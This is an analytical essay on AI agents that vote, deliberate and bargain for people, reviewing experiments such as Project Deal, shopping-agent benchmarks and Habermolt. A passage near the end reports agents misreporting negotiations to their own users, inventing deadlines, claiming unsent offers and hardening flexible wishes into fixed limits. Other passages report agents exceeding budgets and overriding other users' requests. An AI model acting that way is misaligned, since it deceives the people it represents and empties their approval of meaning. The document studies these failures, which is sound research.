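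Reflection takes up the time that delegation was supposed to save. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025), an excerpt from a book by Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, suggests that people could vote on hundreds of ballot questions with AI's help. Thinking about 300 questions for ten minutes each would take 50 hours. An agent could realistically get its user to think hard about only a few issues a year, and would have to decide the rest from what it already knew.

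Users may not like being challenged. Enríquez and colleagues cite experiments in which chatbots that agreed with people made them more extreme and more certain in their views. People considered these chatbots unbiased but saw bias in equally slanted ones that disagreed with them.

### Elected representatives as a precedent

Another reply is that citizens already let other people decide for them. AI Frontiers presents voting agents as an extension of this practice, since nobody can follow most of what a modern government does. Whether elected representatives are a good precedent for voting agents depends on what a representative is.

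The political theorist Hanna Pitkin defined representing as "to make present again", as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation*. The two traditional accounts say that representatives should do this either as delegates, who follow their constituents' preferences, or as trustees, who follow their own judgement of what is best. The CivicU that copies its owner is an extreme kind of delegate. One that votes "better" than its owner, a possibility Frazier also raises, is a trustee. According to the encyclopedia, Pitkin thought that theorists should protect the representative's freedom to judge and the constituents' freedom to object, rather than try to resolve the conflict between the two accounts.

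Pitkin (1967), in *The Concept of Representation*, finds an example of representation without that balance in the work of Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century politician and writer. On her reading, Burke thought that representatives served interests that exist objectively, regardless of who holds them, so a wise enough representative could serve an interest without consulting anyone. This view suits those who cannot speak for themselves, and AI Frontiers suggests agents for children, animals and future generations. A forest cannot take part in a debate, so the case for taking part in person does not count against giving it an agent.

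Adults can say what they want, and an AI trustee may misjudge them. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) found that when language models weighed people's long-term interests, they moved closer to expert consensus on well-understood topics but showed more bias on controversial ones. The pattern was especially clear when the models stood in for Republican and lower-income voters.

Even an accurate delegate may make it harder for its owner to contest its decisions. Revel and Pénigaud draw on Manin's idea that representative government depends on a gap between those who govern and those they govern. A member of parliament is plainly a different person from her constituents, so they can say that she got something wrong. A CivicU is supposed to express its owner's will. If the owner objects to its vote, she seems to be disagreeing with herself, and officials might treat her objection as a passing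 mood. Elected representatives are therefore a weaker precedent for such delegates than they first appear.

Good design could close some of the gap. If an agent presented each vote as a guess and let its owner reverse it before the count, it would be easier to correct than a politician with four years left in office.

Enríquez and colleagues also cite experiments on liquid democracy in which delegating votes to other people did worse than having everyone vote, and worse than letting people abstain. Participants found it hard to judge who would make a good delegate, and a few delegates can end up with many votes. AI representatives avoid part of this problem because each one casts only one person's vote. But if most of them ran on the same model, its leanings could affect thousands of votes.

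### Skills and organisations

AI Frontiers argues for voting agents but also raises the concern that people who use them will lose their political skills. Forgetting how to govern would be more serious than forgetting an outdated skill such as driving a horse and buggy. It would threaten retained control, because an owner may be free to overrule her agent and yet no longer know enough about politics to tell when she should. Enríquez and colleagues make a similar point about people who let language models form their opinions. This is still a forecast, since no population has delegated its votes for long enough to show what happens to its skills.

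In *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow*, the political scientist Henry Farrell complains that proposals for using AI in democracy try to make democracy more deliberative and representative, but not necessarily more powerful. He wants to know how AI will change the groups and parties through which people get others to act.

ISAIAH, a coalition of religious and community groups in Minnesota, has a kind of power that accurate voting might not produce. Its members include churches, Muslim organisations, rural groups and about 500 child-care centres. When the US Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, progressive Christians in the coalition were furious, while many of its Muslim members and some of its rural members supported the ruling. The groups' leaders, who had met regularly for years, argued through the disagreement and stayed together. In 2023 the coalition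 helped win a large package of social legislation, even though the legislation's supporters had only a one-seat majority in the state senate.

Agents that correctly reported every member's opinion on abortion would have found that the coalition had no common position. The coalition held together because its members had come to feel, through working together, that they needed one another. Its success shows how people can gain influence that a count of their separate preferences would not have given them, though one case does not show how often this happens, and many coalitions break up despite their meetings.

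If citizens' organisations decline, citizens may lose influence relative to companies and ministries, which will still be organised, even if agents cast every citizen's vote correctly. The loss would be hard to notice from any one person's choice. A union member who sends an agent to meetings saves an evening and barely weakens the union, but if every member does so, the union may have nobody left who would join a strike. The popularity of agents would therefore be poor evidence that their users were gaining influence.

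The strongest objection to this view is that many people already take little part in politics. Many belong to no political organisation, and AI Frontiers notes that poorer people often vote less. Someone with two jobs who never gets to a meeting has little organised power to lose, and an agent could immediately increase her influence relative to others. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) suggests using agents in public deliberations and lawmaking that people lack the capacity to deal with themselves, though it is wary of replacing human participation altogether. Agents could also do much of the dull work of organising, such as finding people with the same complaint and a date when they can meet.

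The example of elected representatives gives less support to the case for agents. In a later lecture, Pitkin worried that representative government had become a new form of oligarchy, and thought that it supported democracy only where it rested on local participation. If she is right, representation has already done some of the damage that critics expect from agents. A sensible arrangement would have agents organise meetings that people attend themselves.

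### Reasons that the losers can challenge

The argument from legitimacy concerns how people are governed, and it could hold even if nobody lost influence in any of the three senses. Habermas holds that people should be able to accept a law for reasons they could endorse, and to challenge it later with new ones. Revel and Pénigaud apply this idea to systems that read everyone's opinions and write a collective judgement. They welcome such systems as a way for the public to understand itself, but think that making the results binding would be "profoundly disempowering". Nobody can check how a language model weighed a million comments, although anybody can understand how a town counts ballots. If asked to justify the result, the model will produce plausible reasons that may have had nothing to do with how it reached that result. A model also cannot bear moral responsibility for a decision the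 way a judge or a minister can.

These objections are much weaker if each person's agent casts one ordinary ballot. The town can still count the ballots in public, and each owner can check how her own agent voted. Human voters don't have to justify a secret ballot either. The objections apply more strongly to the "massive legislature" that AI Frontiers imagines, where millions of agents debate and pass laws. If the agents settled a bill overnight, people on the losing side would get a new law without an argument for it that they could follow.

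On this account, a law's legitimacy depends on whether people could have taken part, so low participation does not make it illegitimate. Someone who stays at home on election day still has to obey the laws that follow. By the same standard, a person who freely sends an agent has had the chance to take part. The argument from legitimacy therefore allows voluntary delegation, but it counts against a state that assigns voting agents by default and against procedures too fast or complicated for a person to join.

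Wichers's main concern in *Democracy Needs Friction To Function* is the people who lose. Wichers argues that some values conflict permanently, so democracy has to let the losing side keep fighting. The paper distinguishes tools that contribute to political conflict from tools that replace it. Before Japan's lower house election in 2026, a new party called Team Mirai used a chatbot to explain its policies, and received more than 38,000 questions and 6,000 suggestions. The party found many voters who doubted the tax cuts that other parties were promising, decided to represent them, and won 11 seats. The chatbot contributed to the conflict because the party had to defend its choice and voters could reject it, though the software blocked certain terms, which limited its answers on some issues. Wichers counts the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator that drafts statements for a group to agree on,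 as a tool that replaces conflict, because its designers made agreement the goal before anyone had spoken.

Wichers argues that people on the losing side of an algorithm have no standing to contest it, and that better training cannot fix this. The history of kidney transplants in the United States suggests otherwise. David Robinson's book *Voices in the Code* (2022) describes how doctors, patients and donors' families argued for a decade over the algorithm that decides who is offered a kidney. Not everyone was happy with the result, but most of those involved could accept it. People can contest an algorithm if an institution gives them the chance, although few decisions are debated for a decade.

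### What carries over to markets

People also find out what they want by shopping. Someone looking for a flat may insist on a garden until she sees a top-floor flat with evening sun. An agent that had filtered out flats without gardens would never have shown it to her. But few customers discover new preferences while comparing broadband tariffs. Buyers also learn from their mistakes more easily than voters do, since a tenant soon knows whether she misses the garden but a voter never experiences a law that failed to pass.

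The worry about lost skills applies to markets as well. In *Whose Ally Is ‘Your’ Agent?*, Schrage argues that every delegated action strengthens some abilities and weakens others, and describes a finance chief who clears seventeen recommendations from agents after midnight just to empty the queue. Schrage proposes that the agent finish a task but hold back the result until its principal has revised the instructions to reflect a changed understanding of the task. This would apply only to consequential conflicts, since nobody wants to reconsider routine orders such as printer paper. The flat-hunter's agent might show her two very different flats and wait for her to change one of her criteria before booking more viewings.

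Organising with others matters more to tenants and workers than it does in most purchases. A customer's main power is the ability to go elsewhere, which she can do alone, while tenants and workers often cannot easily leave and may have to act together.

Legitimacy is hardly an issue in an ordinary sale, because a contract binds only the people who agreed to it. A customer who changes broadband provider owes the old one no explanation. But some bargains also bind people who did not agree. In the coalition of 10,000 residents described earlier, the resident with lung disease could reasonably demand an explanation from the neighbours whose agents outvoted her.

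## What experiments show when AI agents buy, sell and bargain for people

Sales are easier to study than political decisions because researchers can compare sale prices. Since 2025, several groups have run experiments in which AI agents haggle or shop. Most of these experiments compare one AI agent with another, and few compare an agent with the person it replaces, so the results are often better evidence about relative influence than about whether people gain by delegating.

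### A second-hand market run by agents

In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic set up a market for 69 employees in San Francisco who had volunteered to let AI agents trade their belongings. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports that its model Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. Each agent had $100 to spend. For a week the agents posted listings and haggled on Slack, the company's messaging system, and nobody could approve or stop a deal. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, for things such as a snowboard and a bag of 19 ping-pong balls. The employees then handed over the goods.

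At the same time, Anthropic ran three copies of the market in which no goods changed hands. In the real market and one copy, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most advanced model. In the other two copies, each employee had a 50% chance of getting an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Employees completed a survey about all four markets before learning which one was real.

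Many items sold in more than one market, so Anthropic could compare prices for the same item. On average, an Opus agent earned $2.68 more than a Haiku agent when selling an item and paid $2.45 less when buying one. The mean price was about $20. In one case, an Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. Employees with Opus also completed about two more deals each than those with Haiku. In the real market, employees averaged about five deals each, half of them as seller. At these rates, having the weaker agent would cost someone around $14, not counting the deals it failed to make.

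That $14 is a loss of relative influence, because the person on the other side gains whatever a weak agent gives away in price. The result fits Kulveit's prediction that a loyal agent will lose to a better one, although the gap here came from using different models, not from spending more on the same model.

The price gaps may overstate the difference in bargaining skill, because the agents chose their own trading partners and the Opus agents may have found better opportunities. But the traders were colleagues, and Anthropic had not made the market especially competitive. A company selling to strangers would have more reason to exploit any advantage its agent had.

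Nobody traded in person, so Project Deal cannot show whether the employees lost anything by delegating. Some had probably kept their items only because selling them was too much trouble, and for them even a badly negotiated sale was a gain in outcome influence. Of those asked, 46% said they would pay for such a service. The employees had almost no retained control once trading began, but Anthropic does not think real agents should work this way.

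### Whether people notice a weaker agent

The employees with weaker agents did not seem to notice. They rated the fairness of individual deals on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant the deal favoured neither side. Deals made by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and those made by Haiku agents averaged 4.06. On another seven-point scale, satisfaction was about 0.2 points higher with Opus, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

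Anthropic also showed employees their purchases and sales from all four markets and asked them to rank the results, without explaining how the markets differed. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus result and 11 preferred their Haiku result.

These rankings are weaker evidence than the fairness ratings. With only 28 people, the difference would have been statistically significant only if at least 20 preferred Opus, so the test could easily have missed a moderate preference. The results people ranked also included different goods, so someone who liked what the Haiku agent bought could reasonably rank that market first even if the agent had paid too much.

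Still, someone who gets $38 for a broken bike, like the neighbour who pays $95 for clean air, has no sign that a better price was available. Krier expects users to identify and abandon bad agents quickly, but these users hardly distinguished between two agents even when they could see both agents' results.

### Better sellers and broken budgets

Haggling between more unequal models produced larger gaps. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models bargain over 50 real products, including cars, electronics and homes. Each model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost, which another model had estimated. The buyer's budget ranged from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the wholesale cost.

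OpenAI's o3 was the best bargainer overall, and the much older GPT-3.5 was the worst. As a seller, GPT-4.1 made about 13 times as much total profit as GPT-3.5. GPT-4o-mini, one of the most stubborn sellers, had the highest profit rate, but closing so few deals reduced its total profit. Among Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, larger versions generally bargained better than smaller ones as both buyers and sellers.

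The seller's model affected the average discount far more than the buyer's model did. Changing the buyer's model moved the discount by at most 2.6 percentage points when GPT-3.5 was selling, while changing the seller's model moved it by up to 14.9 points when GPT-3.5 was buying. In Project Deal, by contrast, a better model was worth about as much to buyers as to sellers. One possible reason is that the traders in Project Deal were private individuals in similar positions, whereas the sellers in the simulated shops knew a cost that the buyers did not. If real shops resemble the simulated ones, a better agent is worth more to a shop than to its customers.

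Zhu, Sun and colleagues also found that agents could lose money for the people they represented. Some buyers' agents spent more than their budget or paid more than the retail price. Some sellers' agents accepted less than the product had cost. Other agents kept haggling without reaching a deal. Buyers' agents with large budgets also gave in sooner and got smaller discounts than those with small budgets, although both had instructions to get the lowest possible price.

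In the standard model of delegation, an agent cannot exceed its limit. In these experiments the limit was only a sentence in the agent's instructions, and a payment card that declines anything above $60 would be more reliable. A customer might also do better by telling the agent to spend no more than $50, since an agent that knows about the full $60 could settle too early, but it might then turn down a good contract at $58.

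The newest of these models date from the first half of 2025, so some of the failures are probably rarer now. But the reason for the early settlements is less clear, and agents that follow instructions better might still settle early.

### Choosing from a page of products

Most shops have fixed prices, so a shopping agent's main task is to choose a product. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built an imitation online shop in which an agent sees eight similar products in two rows of four and buys one. The products were real Amazon listings in eight categories, from toothpaste to washing machines. They shuffled the products' positions, varied their prices and ratings, and added labels such as "Sponsored" and "Overall Pick" at random. So any consistent effect of a position or label could not come from the products themselves.

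The latest models they tested almost always obeyed a simple instruction about budget, colour or brand, but a product's position had a large effect on what they chose. The researchers estimated that, with two identical products in the same column, Claude Sonnet 4 was 3.4 times as likely to buy the upper one as the lower one, GPT-4.1 was 2.8 times as likely, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was 1.4 times as likely. GPT-4.1 strongly favoured the first column, Claude the middle two, and Gemini the two on the right.

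The agents tended to avoid products labelled as sponsored and to favour those with the shop's endorsement. In the tests cited by Cheong and colleagues, most models recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents. Both findings can be true, because an agent can avoid products that a shop has labelled as sponsored and still favour those that the company running the agent wants to promote.

The agents also missed some discounts. When one of several otherwise identical products was slightly cheaper, GPT-4.1 failed to pick it about 9% of the time. The older GPT-4o missed a 1% discount in a quarter of trials. These mistakes cost little, since 1% of a $20 lamp is 20 cents, and they became much rarer as the discounts grew.

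Position may matter more to sellers than to the customer. If two staplers are equally good, the customer loses nothing when the agent buys the one in the top row. The shop decides which stapler goes there, and the model's developer determines how much the row matters. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference switched from the bottom row to the top, and sales in the imitation shop shifted between products. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one Fitbit watch 45% of the time, compared with about 25% for the other two models. If most shoppers used the same model, its preferences could determine which brands survived.

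Sellers can also adapt to the agents. Allouah and colleagues gave a seller's AI agent sales data and asked it to rewrite a product's description, without changing the product itself. One rewrite significantly increased the product's market share in a quarter of the trials, and the average gain was between 2.5 and 6 percentage points, depending on the model doing the shopping.

None of this proves that people would choose better. The experiment had no human shoppers, and shops charge for prominent positions because people notice them too. The agent also had little information. It was told that the customer had no particular requirements, and it could not open a page with more details. If it had known that the customer needed a quiet washing machine, for example, it would have had a better reason to choose a product than its position on the page.

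### Whether instructions make up for a weak agent

Better instructions partly made up for agents' weaknesses in the imitation shop. Agents gave more weight to price when the instructions described the customer as price-sensitive, but telling them to ignore a product's position hardly helped.

Some employees in Project Deal asked their agents to bargain hard, while others wanted to seem nice to their colleagues. The aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but their asking prices were also about $26 higher on average. After allowing for that, the instruction had no significant effect. Aggressive buyers did not pay less either. The agents did follow instructions about style, though. When one employee asked for an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, the agent kept up the act throughout.

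Other research has found that instructions affect how well agents negotiate. Vaccaro and co-authors held a competition in which people wrote instructions for negotiating agents, modelled on the political scientist Robert Axelrod's tournament between computer programs. GPT-4.5 then scored each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for how much it emphasised warmth and, separately, dominance. Their paper, *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), reports that warmth was crucial to success. Dominance helped agents claim more of the value when they reached a deal but had no significant effect on other outcomes. Anthropic acknowledges that its own result is also in some tension with work by Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), who found that people's demographics and prompting strategies affected how well their agents performed.

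The competition and Project Deal tested different things. Competitors tried to write the best possible instructions, while the employees in Project Deal mentioned their preferences in a short chat. Project Deal also had few participants, so it could have missed a small benefit from bargaining hard. In both, people chose their own instructions. Someone who thinks to ask for warmth may also write better instructions in other ways, which would make warmth look more useful than it is.

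Anthropic dealt with this problem in a second experiment, *Project Swap* (2026), in which employees in six offices each brought in a book to give away and their agents arranged the swaps. Anthropic then reran every market dozens of times with different models and instructions. Because Anthropic itself varied the instructions, differences between the people who wrote them could not affect the result. The choice of model still made more difference than the instructions to how well an agent negotiated.

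This affects who is likely to lose relative influence. If instructions matter most, people who write well or know how to bargain have an advantage, but others could learn from them or copy their instructions. If the model matters most, people who cannot afford a good one have a disadvantage that careful wording is unlikely to remove.

### What happens when people edit the AI's offers

Checking an agent's work before it goes out can also improve it. Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Agent*, analysed bargaining games that 243 people played online in groups of three. Each player had chips of several colours and a private value for each colour. On each of nine turns, one player offered a swap, such as seven red chips for three green, and the other two privately accepted or declined. Players earned a bonus based on how much they increased the value of their chips.

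Everyone played three games, each with a different form of help from the same AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. An advisor suggested a move, which the player could change. A coach commented on a move the player had drafted. A delegate made the move for the player, who could not veto it. Players could choose not to use the help on any turn, and nobody else knew whether they had.

When participants were asked which they would choose for another game, 44% chose the advisor, 19% the delegate, 15% the coach and 21% no AI. But groups did best with the delegate. Groups without AI in an earlier experiment had achieved 54% of the greatest possible surplus. The estimated improvement over them was 8.4 percentage points with access to the delegate, 2.6 with the coach and 0.6 with the advisor. Only the delegate's effect was statistically significant, and it was no longer significant after the researchers corrected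 for making three comparisons. Although both experiments used the same recruitment and pay, comparing them is also less reliable than comparing groups assigned at random.

Zhu, Thain and colleagues blame the advisor's poor result on a "human filter". Suppose Ann has red chips, each worth 20 cents to her and 60 cents to Ben, while Ben has green chips, each worth 20 cents to him and 60 cents to Ann. Each chip traded creates 40 cents of surplus, so swapping six red for six green creates $4.80. If the advisor suggests this trade but Ann cautiously cuts it to four for four, the surplus falls to $3.20. Both players still gain, so Ann may never realise that her change lost them $1.60 between them.

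In the experiment, people who asked the advisor for an offer changed the advisor's suggestion 29% of the time, and they made the trade smaller more often than larger. The coach influenced players even less. Only 30% of players changed their offer after its feedback, and players kept 96% of their decisions to accept or decline, even when the coach disagreed. Players also wrote about half of all offers without AI help, and these offers tended to be smaller.

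But edits explain only part of the delegate's advantage. Accepted trades created an average of 3.20 units of surplus in games with the delegate and 2.94 in games with the advisor. Trades that began with the AI's help averaged 3.29 and 3.20, and on these figures that difference accounts for only about a sixth of the gap. Most of the gap comes from offers that people wrote without help, which created 3.11 units in games with the delegate and 2.68 in games with the advisor.

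The researchers suggest that the delegate's good offers improved the whole market. Players who had access to the delegate but never used it for an offer gained 21.6% more than players in the earlier experiment, and slightly more than the delegate's own users. There was no sign that the delegates exploited unassisted players. But this result was not statistically significant either, and the researchers warn that skilled players may have chosen to play without help. The advisor's games support that explanation, because they contained about as many good AI trades, yet players who made all their own offers there gained nothing.

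Time pressure may have contributed as well. Players had 60 seconds to make an offer, and the AI took more than ten seconds to respond. Players using the advisor then had to read its suggestion and decide whether to trust it, while those using the delegate had nothing more to do. Players also didn't learn from the instructions that the AI was better at the game than most people. A customer with some experience of the agent and an afternoon to consider an offer might edit the offer more wisely.

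### When the agent has to learn what its principal wants

In the chip game, the AI could not misunderstand what the player wanted, because the researchers set the value of each chip and gave those values to the AI. This made trades easy to score, but it left out one of the hardest parts of representing someone. An edit could correct an error in strategy, but there were no mistakes about the player's wishes to correct. If Ann made a smaller offer because she thought it was fairer, it was counted as a loss, even if she cared more about fairness than about a few cents.

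Outside the laboratory, an edit may correct an agent's mistake. One agent in Project Deal bought its user a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. The agent had judged his taste correctly, but asking him before paying would have saved the money.

Anthropic measured this problem in Project Swap. Participants ranked ten books, and their agents ranked the same books after a five-minute chat. The agents agreed with their users about which of two books was better in 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, but the agents still got almost two pairs in five wrong. The agents traded well, and the market fell short mainly because they had too little information about the people they represented.

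The delegate's advantage in the chip game is therefore most relevant to purchases whose aims are easy to state. A broadband customer who wants a certain speed at the lowest price is in much the same position as a player with numbered chips. Someone choosing a book or a flat has aims that are harder to state, and may lose outcome influence by giving up the chance to correct the agent.

### Users who stay in touch with their agents

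A more recent experiment seems to show that people gain by staying involved. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran 11,200 negotiations with eight models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5. In some, an agent received a description of its user's preferences and bargained alone. In others, the agent discussed the task with its user beforehand, could ask questions during the negotiation, and needed the user's consent to the final deal. Another AI model played the user.

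Agents with an involved user earned 13.7% more on average than agents working alone. They held their positions longer, making five offers per negotiation instead of about three, and usually made smaller concessions. The gain was 7% when the user spoke to the agent only at the beginning, and it disappeared when the user only sent replies such as "I'll leave it to you". The agents working alone already knew their users' preferences, so the extra money probably came from the user's advice and pressure to hold out.

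But agents also misled their own users in 14.3% of the games. Usually they misreported the negotiation, for example by quoting a different price from the one on offer or leaving out an important alternative. Sometimes they invented a deadline or claimed to have sent an offer they had not sent. When users gave no guidance, agents still misled them in 8.6% of games. Agents were false or misleading towards the other side in 5.5% of games when a user was involved, compared with 2.6% when no user was involved.

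Some models misled their users far more often than others. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weaker model in Project Deal, did so in half of the games, while GPT-5.6 Terra did so in 1.6%. Another AI model identified these incidents, so the exact rates may be wrong, but its mistakes are unlikely to explain such a large difference.

Misleading the user did not make deals noticeably better or worse, so people cannot tell from the price that they were misled. Misleading reports also make an approval button less useful. Users in these games could not read their agent's conversation with the other side and had to rely on the agent's account. If the seller is asking $48 but the agent reports $52, the user is deciding whether to approve an offer that does not exist. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the user has formal authority over the deal, but the agent has much of the real authority. Showing the user the actual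 offer next to the agent's summary might help, though Pan and colleagues did not test this in their main comparison.

Agents also exaggerated what their users had asked for. In one game, the user described a price as a strong target and told the agent not to treat it as a minimum, but the agent told the other side that it was "non-negotiable". Agents presented flexible wishes as fixed limits in 17% of negotiations with an involved user, compared with 3% without one. Doing so hardly helped, although Schelling's theory suggests that such a commitment can win a better price. A user could have lost a good deal this way without knowing that the agent had been so inflexible.

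Unlike the simulated users, real users may not always know exactly what each outcome is worth to them, and they may tire of answering questions. A person who gets a message from an agent during dinner may approve the deal just to end the interruption.

### Why the results seem to conflict

In *Choose Your Agent*, people seemed to make trades worse by interfering with the AI, while in Pan and colleagues' experiment, agents earned more when their users took part. The experiments all compare different things.

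| Experiment | Main comparison | Main measure | Closest sense of influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Deal | Stronger and weaker models | Prices and satisfaction | Relative influence |
| *Choose Your Agent* | Groups with AI help and earlier groups without it | Total gain for the group | Outcome influence |
| Pan and colleagues | Agents with and without an involved user | The user's own gain and the agent's honesty | Relative influence and retained control |
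| Allouah and colleagues | The same products in different positions, with different labels | What the agent buys | Relative influence of shops and developers |

The most important distinction is between increasing the total gain and taking a larger share of it. In the games Pan and colleagues used that were almost entirely about dividing money, an involved user increased the agent's gain by 36% when two agents haggled over the price of a single item, and by 26% when they split $100. The user made no significant difference in two other games, where the agents divided several kinds of goods that they valued differently, so a good trade could benefit both.

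The chip game was also about finding trades that benefit both sides, and the researchers measured the group's total gain. So the two experiments largely agree. A user can make an agent hold out for more money, but this mostly takes money from the other side and does little to create better trades. In the main comparison, only one side had an involved user. If both sides had one, much of the 36% would probably disappear, and the agents might more often fail to reach a deal.

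The experiments also differ in how far they compare delegating with acting alone. *Choose Your Agent* comes closest to this comparison, but somebody else had chosen the values its participants were playing for. Project Deal involved real people's wishes and belongings, but had no group that traded without AI. An employee whose Haiku agent sold their bike could therefore have lost relative influence compared with colleagues and still have gained outcome influence compared with keeping the bike.

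### Agents that share a budget

Agents may also have to share resources. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba in four simulated settings where several users' agents depended on the same resource, such as a computing budget or the money for a group food order. In all four, the group did worse when each user had their own agent than when a single agent served everyone.

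The problems varied between models and settings. Some agents stalled as the group grew, some overrode other users' requests, and some made unsupported claims about other people. Simple rules solved some of these problems. When agents shared a budget, it helped to appoint one as leader and state clear priorities. For food orders, requiring an agent to read its messages before ordering rescued more failed orders than trying again did.

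These results compare separate agents with one agent that serves everybody, not with people acting for themselves. They are consistent with the gains from delegation in the chip game, because separate agents could do better than their users and still do worse than a shared agent. But the results are evidence against the idea that easy communication is enough to make people's agents work well together, and the agents in Krier's coalition of 10,000 residents would have to agree on much more than a food order.

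A shared agent avoids some of these failures, but no user has their own representative. If the budget covers only four of five meals, someone still has to decide whose request the agent refuses.

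## What trials show when AI agents deliberate and vote for people

When an agent sells a bike, researchers can compare the price with what another agent got, but they have no price to compare when an agent states an opinion or casts a vote. The person it represents may also never learn what it did. Researchers therefore check whether the agent said what that person would have said and, if it didn't, whether the person corrected it. Few researchers have done this with real users, and most of the evidence on voting comes from simulations.

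### How agents deliberate on Habermolt

Habermolt is a public website where AI agents discuss political, social and ethical questions for their users. A new user chats with an agent, which asks about their views and saves whatever seems worth recording in a text file that serves as its memory. The agent can then take part in deliberations without the user knowing. At intervals the user sets, it looks through the open deliberations and joins those for which its memory seems to hold enough information. In each one, it writes an opinion of two to four sentences on the user's behalf, reads the other opinions, may propose a statement that the whole group could accept, and ranks all the proposed statements.

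The site picks the winning statement by the Schulze method, which compares statements two at a time. A statement that beats every other one wins, and the method has a further rule for cases where none does. Deliberations have no rounds. When an agent proposes a new statement, the site places it in the middle of every existing ranking and recalculates the winner. The other agents can move the new statement up or down later.

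Users can edit their agent's memory, opinions, rankings and statements at any time. Once a week, the site emails each user about the recent action that another AI model rates as most likely to have misrepresented them. When a user sends their agent to a particular deliberation, the agent interviews them on the topic before writing anything. *Habermolt*, the May 2026 report by the researchers who built the site, says it had hosted 140 deliberations, with 159 agents and 2,404 opinions.

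### Opinions that sound alike

The researchers measured how similar the opinions within each deliberation were, on a scale where 1 is the highest similarity. Opinions that agents wrote from memory had an average similarity of 0.745, compared with 0.649 for those written after an interview on the topic. In one deliberation, 36 of the 54 opinions written from memory began with the words "Technical safety governance is", although all but one of the agents had a substantial memory.

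Some users connected agents that they ran themselves, presumably on a wider range of models. These agents' opinions were just as alike, with a similarity of 0.747, so this is probably not a quirk of one model. The opinions of agents with longer memories were, if anything, slightly closer to everyone else's.

One explanation is that a model falls back on its own standard answer when its memory contains little about the topic. If ten residents held ten different views of a factory and their agents all reported moderate concern, the deliberation would show a consensus that did not exist among the residents. But the comparison includes only 33 opinions written after an interview, against 766 written from memory. People who complete an interview on a topic may also have more unusual views about it. Similar opinions can also be accurate, since people sometimes agree. The researchers did not ask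 users to rate how well each opinion matched their own, which would have been a more direct test.

### Users who rarely correct their agents

Of the 91 users whose agents on the site had submitted an opinion, only 8 revised one. The other 83 may have been satisfied or may never have looked at what their agents submitted. As in Project Deal, a lack of complaints is poor evidence that an agent is doing well.

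Users rarely corrected their agents. In 12 recorded exchanges, a user told an agent what was wrong with an opinion, and 9 of these ended with a new version. About half of the complaints followed an email that pointed users to risky opinions, so the count overstates how often people correct their agents unprompted.

Users mostly softened claims that were too strong. One changed a description of AI from "essential infrastructure" to "supporting infrastructure". Others added a position that the agent had left out, and one complained, "I don't even know what this is saying." The site's instructions may have caused some of the overstatement. The site requires agents to open with a clear claim and forbids them to use "however" or present both sides. These rules were meant to prevent bland summaries, but many people's opinions include qualifications.

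Users did not always get the corrections they asked for. One user objected to an argument for world government by citing the failure of Soviet central planning. The agent conceded the historical point in its new version but kept the same conclusion, and the user gave up. In two of the nine successful exchanges, users had to add whole sentences themselves.

Correcting an agent's memory also changes only what the agent writes afterwards. If an agent has repeated a mistake in 30 deliberations, the user has to find and fix 30 opinions, so the most active agents take the most work to correct. The site has no way to distinguish a user who is correcting an error from one who has changed their mind. Habermolt leaves its users more control than most systems do, since they can inspect and change almost everything, but this control has little effect if they do not use it.

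### Statements people can accept and statements they can act on

A group is more likely to agree that AI companies should be transparent than that they must publish a particular document within 30 days of releasing a model. An official can act on the second statement, but it also gives people more to object to. The researchers tested this trade-off on 10 deliberations, producing a joint statement for each in 10 different ways.

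Two AI judges, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, scored the results. For each agent, a judge read the user's stored profile and opinion and decided whether the new statement represented that user better than a baseline statement. A single model had written the baseline after reading all the opinions. The judges also rated how easily an official could act on each statement, from 1 for a general principle to 5 for text that read like legislation.

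| How the statement was produced | Preferred to the baseline: OpenAI judge | Preferred to the baseline: Anthropic judge | Ease of acting on it: OpenAI judge | Ease of acting on it: Anthropic judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habermolt's agents propose and rank statements | 62% | 93% | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| One model writes the baseline | n/a | n/a | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| One model writes, with instructions to be specific | 26% | 87% | 3.9 | 2.9 |

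Habermolt's own method produced the most representative statements, but they were vague, and the specific statements were much easier to act on. *Habermolt* concludes that agents do not recognise the specific statements as their own, but the two judges disagreed sharply. The OpenAI judge usually preferred the baseline, while the Anthropic judge rated the specific statements almost as representative as Habermolt's. The size of the trade-off therefore depends heavily on which model judges.

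No users scored the statements, and the judges knew the users only through what the agents had stored and written. If an agent had misunderstood its user, the judges would have rated a statement that repeated the misunderstanding as representative.

### An AI mediator for people who are present

Habermolt takes its name and voting method from the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator that Google DeepMind researchers presented in 2024. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes the process. Members of a small group each write a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One model drafts many possible group statements. A second model predicts how each member would rank them, and the machine counts these predicted rankings as votes. The members then rank the leading statements themselves and criticise the winner.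 The machine writes new versions, the members rank those, and then they choose between the original and revised winners. The process takes about 15 minutes per question.

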